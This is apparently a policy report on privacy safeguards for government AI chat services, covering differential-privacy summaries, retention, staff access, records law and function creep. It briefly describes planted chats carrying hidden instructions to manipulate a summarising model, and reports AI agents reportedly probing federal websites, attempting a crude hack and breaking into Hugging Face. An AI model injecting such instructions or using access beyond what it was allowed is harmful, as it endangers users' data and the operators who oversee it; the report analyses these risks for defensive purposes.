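Google's researchers built a similar system that uses differential privacy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, add noise at several points:

1. Software groups the conversations around central points that it calculates with noise, so no single conversation can move a point much.
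2. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips those that appear too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. Software counts the keywords in each group and adds noise to the counts.
4. Another model writes the summary from the most common keywords alone.

The model that writes the summary receives no conversations or descriptions of them, so instructions hidden in a planted chat can't reach it. They can at most influence which keywords the earlier model picks, and the noise limits how much any one conversation affects the result.

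This protection makes the summaries much less useful. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those from a simplified version of Clio and measured how many of the same topics Urania covered. The table adds up the privacy budgets of the separate steps. Its last column shows how much more likely one conversation could make a particular result.

| Total epsilon | Topics covered | Largest change in likelihood |
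|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | No limit |
| 17 | 72% | About 24 million times |
| 14 | 46% | About 1.2 million times |
| 8 | 27% | About 3,000 times |
| 5 | 8% | About 150 times |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 under the weakest protection to 300 under the strongest. The remaining summaries were sometimes wrong. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the question under "Russian Language Support and Communication", but Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues think the word "Russian" may have been missing from the list of keywords. A benefits team that relied on such summaries could easily miss the new scam letter.

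Knop and Liu emphasise the more encouraging result that language models acting as judges preferred Urania's summaries up to 70% of the time. But when a model scored the two kinds of summary separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. The preference is therefore weak evidence that either kind would help a team find problems.

Google's own privacy test was also weak. Its researchers tried to detect whether one sensitive conversation was in a set of 100. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, they scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With only 200 runs, a gap that small could be due to chance.

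The CLIOPATRA attack is a much harder test, although one of its three authors, Peter Kairouz, also helped to create Urania. Annamalai and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by using the possible diseases as the keyword list. At ε = 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise often put an unrelated disease in the summary, so an attacker who saw a disease there could no longer be sure it was the patient's.

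The formal guarantee at ε = 25 is nevertheless almost worthless, because it allows one conversation to make a result up to e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times as likely. Urania resisted the one attack tested, but a better attack might succeed without breaking the guarantee. At ε = 50, the same attacker was again right every time when Urania ran on Qwen. Knop and Liu's claim that the guarantee "makes it impossible for the LLM to reveal sensitive data" is therefore too strong unless ε is small, and at a small ε Urania loses most of the topics.

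### Which kind of protection a public service needs

A government service such as America.gov is more exposed to planted questions than Anthropic's research programme, because anyone can type into it without an account. The most likely attacker may be someone who already knows the target well, such as a former partner or a landlord, and wants to learn about an illness or a benefit claim. If the department publishes a report on the first of every month, the attacker also knows when to plant the questions.

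Requiring users to sign in makes the attack harder if the minimum group size is measured in accounts, because the attacker then needs dozens of accounts. Verifying the identity behind each account would make it harder still, but it would also link a real name to every question about debt or illness, which is a large loss of privacy in exchange for safer summaries.

A department also has less control than a company over who eventually sees its reports. Ministers may want to publish them, and members of the public can request them under freedom of information law. The law generally exempts personal data, but officials must recognise the data before they can withhold it, and the disguised attack produced summaries that looked harmless.

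Anything that might leave the team would be safer with a fixed list of labels, such as "Universal Credit: reduced hours" or "complaint about a late payment". A model assigns one label to each question, and the department publishes only the totals. Annamalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's system similarly uses preset labels and requires a minimum of 100 users for any published result. With fixed labels, an attacker has no free text to manipulate but can still plant chats to push a rare label past the minimum, then subtract those chats from the total.

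Adding noise to the totals protects against that subtraction, because differential privacy holds even if the attacker wrote every other question in the log. The noise also reduces accuracy far less than in Urania, which uses more than half its privacy budget to work out the groups. With a fixed list, one question changes one total by 1, so at ε = 1 for each question, every total would have the same typical error of 1.4 as a single count, whether the list had 10 labels or 300. Planted questions can still make a subject look more popular than it is.

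Fixed labels can't reveal a scam letter that nobody expected. To find one, a few authorised staff could use free-text summaries like Clio's, made from a random sample of conversations and kept inside the team. Informal privacy protection is reasonable here, as long as the department treats the summaries as personal data and doesn't describe them as anonymous. Once staff spot the scam, they can write a label for it in their own words and include it in the next published count.

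## Setting who may read a record and when it is deleted

A department that publishes only totals may still hold every conversation used to calculate them. The harm those conversations can cause depends on how long the department keeps them and who can open them.

### How long governments keep conversations

The Government Digital Service keeps GOV.UK Chat's questions and answers for 12 months, even if the user clears the history. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) deletes transcripts from its simpler chatbot after 90 days, according to its December 2025 transparency record, *Contact Centre Chatbot service*. About 300,000 people use that chatbot each month. It replies with answers that staff wrote in advance and passes harder questions to an adviser.

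The American documents cover tools for staff. GSA (2026) gives a 30-day retention period for raw prompts (the text that employees type or paste) in its own version of USAi. The US health department's privacy assessment of ChatGPT (HHS, 2025) gives the same period.

The last column of the table applies the same imaginary traffic to each service, to show the effect of the retention period alone.

| Service | Who types into it | Retention period | Questions held at once, at 1,000,000 a month |
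|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | The public | 12 months | 12 million |
| DVLA chatbot | The public | 90 days | About 3 million |
| USAi at GSA, raw prompts | Staff | 30 days | About 1 million |
| USAi at GSA, redacted prompts | Staff | No end date given | Grows by 1 million a month |
| ChatGPT at HHS | Staff | 30 days | About 1 million |

An intruder who copied the whole log in one night would get twelve times as many questions from a 12-month log as from a 30-day one. The ratio would be smaller if the intruder went unnoticed and kept copying new questions. After two months, they would have about 3 million questions from the shorter log and 14 million from the longer one.

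Keeping records longer also links more text to each account code, which makes the person easier to identify. If someone asks 10 questions a month, a 30-day log would hold 10 of their questions and a 12-month log would hold 120.

A 30-day limit may also cover only one copy. GSA lets other systems, such as analytics platforms, take in USAi conversations and expects each to follow its own deletion schedule. GSA keeps the redacted prompts for analytics and product improvement, under a federal schedule for short-lived records. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, that schedule covers records an agency needs for less than 180 days or uses only to create a later record. Redacted prompts that GSA still wanted after a year would be hard to fit into either group.

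The HHS assessment states that ChatGPT "will train the model on personal inputs for optimization", although another answer on the same form lists no secondary uses of personal data. If ChatGPT does train on these inputs, deleting a prompt after 30 days won't remove what the model has already learned from it.

### What a safety team could do with a year of conversations

The Government Digital Service says it keeps analytics data for a year to find problems that its testing missed, but its October 2025 notice gives no separate reason for keeping the conversations that long.

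Some problems take months to appear. Questions about tax returns peak in January, for example, so a team may want to compare one January with the next. It could do this with totals, which it can keep for years, and a small sample of conversations. If the team saved 1,000 random conversations a month without account codes, it would have 12,000 after a year instead of 12 million. A fault that affected one answer in 1,000 would still appear about 12 times in the sample.

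Developers may need more than 30 days to fix and retest the system after a successful jailbreak, but they can copy that one conversation to a separate store with its own deletion date.

The best argument for keeping records longer is that users may need them as evidence. A claimant normally has a month to challenge a decision about a British benefit, but can ask to make a late challenge up to 13 months after the decision. If the assistant gave wrong advice, the conversation may be the claimant's only proof. This would justify keeping a year of conversations for the user to read. The service could block its own staff from reading them after 30 days, unless the user asked for help with a complaint.

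A team may also want to warn people who received a wrong answer. If it discovers in June that the assistant has been giving the wrong answer about carers since March, a 30-day log would identify only the people who asked in the past month. Keeping a list of account codes and the GOV.UK pages behind each answer for longer would let the team reach the others without storing what they wrote. The list would still be personal data, since a page about driving with epilepsy may suggest an illness, but it would reveal much less than the questions.

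### Opening one conversation

Suppose someone writes to a benefits assistant, "They've stopped my money again. I know what time the manager at the Aldmoor office goes home." This could be a threat, or the writer may have waited outside until closing time to speak to the manager. A careful procedure for finding out has four steps:

1. Software flags the message. Staff can't browse the log, so they see only flagged messages and a random sample.
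2. A reviewer reads a redacted version, with "PLACE" instead of "Aldmoor" and no account code.
3. If the reviewer thinks someone needs to act, they record a reason and ask to see who wrote the message. A second person, from outside the reviewer's team, approves or refuses.
4. The system records who opened what, when and why, and an auditor outside the team checks those entries.

DVLA gives access to transcripts only to line managers and quality staff whose jobs require it. The Government Digital Service requires permission to open GOV.UK Chat's data and logs all access to its administration site. Neither agency's official documents describe a requirement to approve each conversation that staff open. GSA comes closer to this, because its technical support staff get access to limited conversation data only when an incident requires it.

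The first step fails if it produces too many flags. In this report's invented example, a detector with a second automatic check passed about 116 questions a month to reviewers, or five or six each working day. Without the second check, reviewers would receive about 240 a day, and once tired, they would probably start dismissing flags or requesting identities without much thought.

Redaction can hide a detail the reviewer needs. The reviewer can't warn the Aldmoor office, for example, without knowing which office the message was about. If the only way to find out is to open the full record, reviewers will routinely ask to do so. The software should therefore be able to reveal one detail at a time. The department could then warn the office before anyone learned the writer's name, which it might never need. A reviewer who lives in Aldmoor may recognize the writer even in a redacted record, so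 reviewers shouldn't handle messages from their own area.

The second person may approve every request. A manager can check for this by counting refusals and occasionally submitting a test request with a poor reason, such as "user seems odd". Approval also takes time, and someone could die if nobody is on duty to give it. A service can let one reviewer see an identity immediately in an emergency, as long as someone else examines the decision the next day. If half of all requests are marked as emergencies, reviewers are probably avoiding the approval step.

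An audit happens after the reviewer has read the conversation, and it can easily miss misuse. Suppose staff open 1,000 conversations in a month and an auditor checks 50 at random. If staff opened one conversation improperly, the auditor has a 5% chance of checking it. If they opened ten improperly, the chance of checking at least one is about 40%. Auditors should instead check every case in which someone saw a user's identity, since there should be far fewer of these.

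Some staff misuse their access to records. In a 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA) listed 12 cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused its surveillance systems, in several cases to look up partners. One employee searched for a phone number she had found in her husband's phone because she suspected an affair. The agency learned of it because she told its security staff. Twelve cases in ten years is few for such a large agency, but the letter could include only the cases it knew about.

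### Administrators and suppliers

The four steps apply to people who use the review screen, but a database administrator can often read the log without using that screen. The encryption on GOV.UK Chat's database protects the questions if someone steals a disk, but not if someone signs in with a valid password, because the system then decrypts the data for them. One remedy is to keep the account codes in a separate database that a different team controls, so that no single administrator can connect a question to a person.

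Administrators may work for a supplier. At HHS, contractors are the main administrators of the cloud system that manages ChatGPT accounts. The department requires a thorough background investigation before it appoints an administrator, and annual security training afterwards. The investigation may keep out people with a record of dishonesty, but neither it nor the training limits what an approved administrator can open.

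DVLA lets its contact-centre supplier access data only to investigate and resolve incidents. It also discloses that eight developers and four administrators can access the chatbot software. Few agencies publish such figures, although they would help outsiders notice if access grew.

GSA's documents about USAi are harder to reconcile. Its trial privacy policy says the companies that supply the models have no access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents. Its June assessment says "AI Service Providers" receive prompts and responses for processing, under contracts that forbid training on government data. Both could be true if the providers are cloud companies that run the models on GSA's behalf. The two documents also differ about administrators. The assessment says they control users and settings, while the privacy policy gives each partner agency's administrator access to that agency's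 conversation logs for a limited period. An employee who read only the assessment could reasonably conclude that the administrator can't see their prompts.

A supplier can also go out of business. When the chatbot company Character.AI was in bankruptcy in October 2026, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office warned in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that a sale of the company or its assets raised serious concerns about users' privacy. A department can reduce this risk by holding the log in its own accounts, as the Government Digital Service does, or by requiring the supplier to delete its copies every month.

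### Public-records law

A department can't always delete a record on the schedule it promised in its privacy notice. Public records laws require officials to preserve evidence of what government did, and in the United States officials and campaigners disagree about whether that evidence includes what employees type into an AI tool.

Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) describes a memo of 21 August 2026 from the National Archives, which oversees federal records. Under the memo, a document is a federal record only if an agency made or received it in the course of public business and it is worth preserving as evidence of the agency's activities or for the information in it. An employee who asks a chatbot a few background questions and never uses the answers probably hasn't created a record. If the employee saves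 the prompts in an agency system and circulates them to colleagues, the prompts probably are records, and the agency can delete them only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies that don't create records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. In the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), the lawyer Steve Zansberg describes how reporters used Washington State's public-records law to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of staff in two cities. They found alleged bid-rigging, and a mayor's letter, half of it written by ChatGPT, seeking funds for a Native American tribe. The US housing department and the city of Colorado Springs refused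 similar requests, arguing in part that the conversations were part of officials' private deliberations. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether the public can see officials' AI chats.

The campaigners want to see how officials use their power, and that reason doesn't extend to questions from citizens, such as a claimant asking about chemotherapy. The memo covers tasks that employees do with AI, such as research and drafting. It doesn't discuss assistants for the public, but its two tests would still apply. An agency that stores a citizen's question in its own system has probably received it, but a routine question that software answered and nobody used is weak evidence of what the agency did. An agency could reasonably decide that most such questions aren't records, or that they are short-lived records it may delete when it no longer needs them.

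Monitoring can turn part of a log into a record. The memo gives the example of an agency that stores an audit trail of everything its employees do with an AI tool. Storing the trail doesn't by itself make it a record, but the part about one employee becomes a record when the security department uses it to investigate that employee. By the same reasoning, a citizen's conversation would become a record when a reviewer copied it into an investigation file. It could then be kept for years longer than the rest of the log, even if the flag was a false alarm. A department should therefore seek approval for a short retention period for the files of investigations that found nothing.

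The same thing happens when staff copy a conversation into a case file. In December 2025, Massachusetts began a pilot in which software transcribes and summarizes phone calls about food benefits. A caseworker reviews each summary and saves it to the caller's benefits record. The Shoestring, a local news outlet, reported in April 2026 that the calls may include medical history or immigration status, and that the state applies its existing retention policies to the summaries. If a summary mentions a caller's illness, deleting the transcript promptly would therefore do little to protect the caller's privacy.

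State laws can also cover records on a supplier's computers. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* quotes a North Carolina appeals court that rejected a city's claim that a link to a survey on the consultancy EY's website was not a public record. A department that leaves its chat log with a supplier shouldn't assume the law will treat the log as the supplier's.

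In Britain, a public authority commits a crime if it destroys a record to keep it from someone who has requested it and is entitled to it. Routine deletion under a published schedule is lawful, so a short retention period has to be in place before a request arrives.

### Court orders

A court can suspend deletion for all of a service's users at once. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and argued that chats users deleted might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete. OpenAI, which normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order overrode its users' choices, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

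The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the two sides, which Wang approved in October. OpenAI resumed its usual deletions but had to keep what it had already preserved and future chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified. So the end of the order didn't mean that OpenAI erased a conversation a user had deleted in June 2025. Later in the same case, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats after removing identifying details, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

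OpenAI said the preservation order didn't affect business customers whose contracts prevented it from storing their chats. A government service that stores no chats would have the same protection. A similar order could force a service that promises to delete all chats after 30 days to keep them longer.

A lawsuit can stop deletion even without a court order, because American courts expect anyone who reasonably anticipates a lawsuit to preserve the relevant evidence. If claimants sued over wrong advice about a carer's benefit, the department would have to keep the conversations about that benefit. If conversations were labelled by subject, it could find those and continue deleting the rest. Otherwise, it might have to stop all deletion until the case ended, which could take years.

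### What breaches show about storage

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had used US government websites in unexpected ways. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the agents accessed public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, as well as Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no access to the regulator's accounts or non-public information, so the incident is not direct evidence of the danger to government chat logs.

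Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also attempted a crude hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce reported further activity aimed at other federal agencies and five states' websites, though it couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is more worrying because OpenAI's models broke in. A department should assume that automated attackers will test its systems more often, but none of these incidents exposed a government's stored conversations.

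Older breaches are more relevant. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries, including users' chats, open to the internet without a password. The Vancouver schools also exposed pupils' writing through links that needed no password. Both cases involved ordinary carelessness that encryption would not have prevented.

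Keeping old records can make a data breach more harmful. In May 2025, Britain's Ministry of Justice announced that attackers had downloaded a large amount of Legal Aid Agency data about people who had applied for legal aid online since 2010. The data may have included criminal histories and debts. Someone who applied in 2011 was still at risk 14 years later, though the agency may have had good reasons to keep some old applications.

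Massachusetts has had to answer similar worries about the ChatGPT-based assistant that it announced in February 2026 for about 40,000 state employees. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant* describes a "walled-off environment" whose data doesn't train public models. Jason Snyder, the state's technology secretary, told the reporter Jennifer Smith that OpenAI's contract requires it to keep the data in Massachusetts and that the state regularly checks whether the protections work. He also said that managers can't see their employees' prompts.

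After the hacking incidents, Smith (2026) asked the state again and reported in October, in *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*, that officials still considered residents' data safe, while privacy advocates had concerns. Snyder's earlier assurances deal well with the risks that OpenAI might train on the data and that colleagues might read it, but they are weaker against an outside attacker. Snyder argued that a leak would be "a public embarrassment" for OpenAI, which gives the company a reason to be careful. But an attacker could still take whatever the system had stored, and OpenAI's embarrassment would not help a resident whose medical history had leaked.

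## Stopping monitoring data from being used for other purposes

Function creep is the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one it was set up for. For example, the police or another department may ask for monitoring logs, and encryption and staff vetting don't help if the law lets them have the logs. European and UK law tries to prevent function creep through purpose limitation, the rule that a body may not use data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one. Function creep often begins with an exception to this rule.

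Public AI assistants are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence comes from earlier cases where people gave a government information for one purpose and officials used it for another.

### Singapore's TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether in 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. That June, the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said there was "no intention" to use it to catch people who broke rules, according to CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) later reminded Parliament that several ministers had given blanket assurances that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

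Phones and small wearable tokens recorded which other devices had been close by, but not where. The records stayed encrypted on the device, which deleted them after 25 days. Health officials received a copy only if they needed to trace someone's contacts.

The police asked for TraceTogether data while investigating a murder committed in May 2020. They could because Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets them order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and the app was not exempt. The public found out on 4 January 2021, when a member of Parliament asked about it. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered that the police could obtain any data, including TraceTogether's. The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, admitted that he had not thought of the Code when he spoke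 earlier.

By the time the government corrected its promise about how TraceTogether data would be used, 78% of residents had joined. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, opposition leader Singh (2021) told Parliament that some people suspected the government of keeping quiet until enrolment reached its 70% target. Singh offered no evidence that it had, but a government invites that suspicion when it corrects a promise after people have signed up.

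In February 2021 Parliament restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. An official who misused the data could go to prison for two years, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act On The Use Of Personal Digital* (2021). Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) refused some members' requests to add lesser offences, such as molestation. It also revealed that the police request for data in a murder case had produced nothing useful because the suspect's phone didn't have the app.

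That was still the only request in April 2022 (Shanmugam, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data for Criminal*, 2022). The government had deleted almost all the data by February 2024. The police will keep the remaining data, from the murder case, indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024).

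Few people left TraceTogether. Balakrishnan (2021), in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, reported 1,155 requests to leave by the end of April 2021, compared with 4.9 million people enrolled. The low number is weak evidence that people didn't mind, because they could stop taking part without leaving. Singh had heard of users who opened the app to enter a building and then switched off Bluetooth, which the tracing depended on.

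### Germany's Luca app

During the pandemic, German restaurants had to collect guests' contact details. The law already limited how these details could be used, but police in several states used the paper lists to look for suspects and witnesses. Niedernhuber (2020) argues in *Die Verwendung von Corona-Gästelisten zur Strafverfolgung* that this was unlawful because no sufficiently specific statute allowed it. In November 2020 the federal parliament settled the question by banning any use of the lists except contact tracing.

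Luca replaced the paper lists with a code that guests scanned at the door. It held each guest's name, address, phone number and length of stay, according to IAPP's *Police use COVID-19 tracking data to identify witnesses* (2022).

In November 2021 a man fell to his death after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, police and prosecutors asked the local health office for the restaurant's Luca records. The health office got the details of 21 people from the app's operator and passed them on, and the police phoned or visited those people. 9to5Mac reports that the authorities apparently faked an infection at the restaurant to get the data.

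The regional broadcaster SWR reported the story in January 2022. The state's data protection commissioner opened an investigation within days, and the authorities admitted acting unlawfully (Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022). The prosecutors apologised to the 21 people.

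Two months later, senior prosecutors in Koblenz reviewed the case and decided that the access had been lawful. The state's justice minister would explain their reasons only in a closed session. The ban had no exception for serious crime. According to Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (2022), the prosecutors nevertheless also approved the use of paper lists after the ban in two cases of attempted manslaughter and one of suspected gang theft, because they judged the offences serious enough to outweigh the guests' privacy. The only use they rejected was to identify a man accused of sexually insulting a waitress.

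### British councils and covert surveillance

Britain's example involves a power to watch people rather than an existing database. Ministers presented the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 chiefly as a way to fight terrorism and organised crime, but it also let local councils secretly follow people to prevent or detect any crime or disorder, however minor.

In 2008, officials from Poole council followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. The officials noted when the mother and children got into the car. The family did live in the area. The parents learned of the surveillance from the council and complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in 2010 that it had been unlawful.

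Parliament tightened the rules in 2012. Councils now need a magistrate's approval, and they can generally use this kind of surveillance only for offences that carry at least six months in prison. In 2016, the Guardian published the results of freedom of information requests by the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, which showed that 186 councils had authorised about 55,000 days of covert surveillance over five years. The targets included people suspected of feeding pigeons and owners of barking dogs.

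### American tax records

After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed the Tax Reform Act of 1976, which made tax records confidential. Many immigrants without legal status pay tax, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds their names, taxpayer numbers and home addresses. For decades, the IRS assured them that it would not use their information for immigration enforcement, according to a lawsuit described in Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

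In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people and received 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

The tax code lets the IRS help with criminal investigations under certain conditions. The requesting agency must supply the person's address as well as their name, so that it can ask only about people it has already identified, as CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains. In practice, if a person's name and number matched, the IRS's procedure required only five or nine digits in the address field, to stand in for a postcode. The recipients must also be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, but one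 ICE employee received all the results.

The details became public because taxpayers' groups, unions and community organisations sued. The government disclosed at a hearing that a single employee had received the file. In February 2026 an IRS official admitted that some of the addresses ICE supplied read "Unknown Address" or lacked a street name.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Federal trial court, Washington | The IRS must stop sharing addresses with ICE except in strict compliance with the tax code |
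| 5 February 2026 | Federal trial court, Massachusetts | ICE and its parent department may not view or use the addresses they already have |
| 24 February 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to block the agreement itself, because the code allows the IRS to share addresses on a proper request |
| 8 September 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the November order, because the IRS's actual procedure probably breaks the code |

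The two appeal rulings are compatible because the agreement required compliance with the tax code, but the procedure the IRS then built did not comply. The government also appealed against the Massachusetts order. At the hearing on 7 October, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's argument could expose nearly anyone's tax return (Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

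The number of illegal disclosures depends on the test used. Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) uses the judge's figure, which counts every address the IRS released after matching a name and number but without checking the address. The IRS admitted only that potentially incomplete addresses made up less than 5% of the total, or fewer than about 2,400 people.

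The administration justified sharing data for more than criminal investigations. A statement quoted by Fox News (2026) called sharing information between agencies essential for finding violent criminals, removing people from voter rolls, and checking which benefits they used. The Massachusetts judge found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping the addresses for criminal cases separate from ordinary deportation work.

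### Private chats as evidence

Companies that run chatbots never promised as much as Singapore's ministers did. The companies' privacy policies have long allowed them to obey court orders, though many users probably haven't read that part.

In October 2025, Forbes found the first known American warrant for a ChatGPT user's data among unsealed court papers in Maine. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify a man they suspected of running child abuse websites. He had told an undercover agent about harmless prompts he had typed into ChatGPT, and the warrant ordered OpenAI to hand over the details of whoever had entered them. The investigators identified him by other means, but the warrant showed that police can use the wording of an innocent question to trace an account.

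OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The number is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it doesn't include chats that police found on suspects' phones.

Lawyers in civil cases also seek chat histories. When a teenager sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health, the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. In Florida, police used a man's chats to show that his threats were credible in a stalking case that began when OpenAI alerted the FBI. American law generally gives conversations with chatbots none of the protection it gives conversations with a lawyer, doctor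 or therapist.

### What government privacy notices already permit

The October 2025 privacy notice for GOV.UK Chat gives court orders and crime prevention as reasons the Government Digital Service may share data. A department has to obey a court order, and a judge has reviewed the request first, but sharing data to prevent crime is usually voluntary. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organisation give the police personal data without following some of the normal rules if following them would harm an investigation, but it doesn't require the organisation to share the data.

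If a detective emailed to ask what a named claimant had typed about working for cash, the department could refuse and wait for an order, or it could send the conversation the same afternoon. Users can't tell from the notice which it would do.

Purpose limitation wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats detecting crime and assessing tax, among other purposes, as compatible with whatever the data was collected for. If people gave their data by consent, as the October notice assumed, the department can use this rule only where it can't reasonably be expected to ask for consent again. The police would usually argue that asking would warn the suspect.

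In its privacy assessment of the USAi assistant for federal staff, GSA (2026) lists "mission creep" as a risk and warns that systems receiving exported chats could use them for unintended purposes. Its safeguards are mostly internal, such as written policies and a committee that reviews new uses, so GSA could change them itself. The assessment also allows further sharing "subject to GSA policy and applicable law".

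The Privacy Act offers only limited protection against this reuse. It restricts disclosure only of records in a system of records, and GSA has concluded that USAi isn't one. Even where the Act applies, an agency can give a record to another agency for law enforcement without a judge's approval, as long as the head of that other agency asks in writing. If the government adds applications to America.gov as planned, conversations there will become much more useful for law enforcement because they will be easier to connect to a name.

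### Where the limits held

Australia's federal contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, had stronger legal protection than TraceTogether. In May 2020 Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing. The law overrode other statutes, so the police couldn't get the data even with a warrant, except to investigate breaches of the ban. Forcing someone to use the app was also a crime. The intelligence services' watchdog found that agencies had picked up some app data by accident while lawfully collecting other information, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. The government shut the app down in August 2022.

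The police probably lost little when the federal ban kept them from using COVIDSafe data, since the app found only two infected people whom ordinary contact tracers had missed. The state governments' own check-in apps held more useful records of who had been where, and the ban didn't cover them. Police in Western Australia obtained records from the state's app while investigating the murder of a former motorcycle gang leader, although the state had told the public that the data was for contact tracing only. The state parliament banned such access in June 2021.

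Other governments avoided the problem by not collecting a list of people's contacts. Germany's official Corona-Warn-App used a design by Apple and Google in which each phone broadcast random codes that changed every few minutes and stored the codes it received from other phones. If someone tested positive, their phone could upload its own recent codes, which everyone else's phone downloaded and checked for a match. Officials never learned who had met whom, so they had no such records to give the police. They also couldn't phone an infected person's contacts, and many German states had paid for Luca so that health officials could do this.

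Bavaria replaced Luca with the official app in January 2022, two weeks after the Mainz story. Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Bayern setzt künftig auf anonymisierte Corona-Kontaktverfolgung* (2022) attributes the change to the Omicron variant, which called for different tools, so it would be wrong to credit the scandal alone.

### How often it happens

Famous cases are a biased sample. The public heard about them because a politician asked the right question, a journalist found out or somebody sued. Databases that officials use only as promised rarely make the news, and neither do those they misuse without anyone noticing. Nobody seems to have counted how many government databases stay within their original purpose, so the famous cases can show how data comes to be used for other purposes but not how likely that is.

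Some places have counts of law enforcement requests for data from individual systems, but others don't. A member of Berlin's parliament asked how often the city's police and prosecutors had requested contact-tracing data, and the interior department replied that it kept no such statistics (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Datenabfragen durch Sicherheitsbehörden bei Luca-App-Betreibern und Gesundheitsämtern* (2022)). Bavaria's police reported no cases involving the contact-tracing app Luca. According to the Bayerischer Landtag, a bar owner once gave officers a page of a guest list without being asked, and they didn't use it.

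| Data | Known uses for another purpose |
|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | 1 police request by April 2022 |
| Contact data in Rhineland-Palatinate, after the ban | 1 use of Luca data and 5 of paper lists |
| Luca data in Bavaria | None known |
| Contact data in Berlin | No count kept |
| US tax records shared with ICE | 47,289 addresses |
| ChatGPT accounts, second half of 2025 | More than 80 accounts disclosed to governments |

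Tax records account for almost all of the total. There were a few requests for contact tracers' data, each about one incident, while the IRS received a single request for data on 1.28 million people. A team that prepares only for a detective requesting a single conversation therefore overlooks the more harmful case, a bulk request.

### The steps by which it happens

The tax case went through four steps:

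1. The data existed in a form that identified people.
2. An exception allowed another agency to have some of it.
3. Software linked it to that agency's own records.
4. The new use became routine, so that nobody considered each person separately any more.

Exceptions to a limit on data use often come from laws that are older than the system or have nothing to do with it. Singapore's police already had the power to obtain TraceTogether data when ministers promised that it would be used only for contact tracing, and Vivian Balakrishnan, one of those ministers, had not thought of that power. A department that writes a privacy notice should therefore ask its lawyers which existing powers could be used to obtain the monitoring log, including those of the tax authority and the department's own fraud team.

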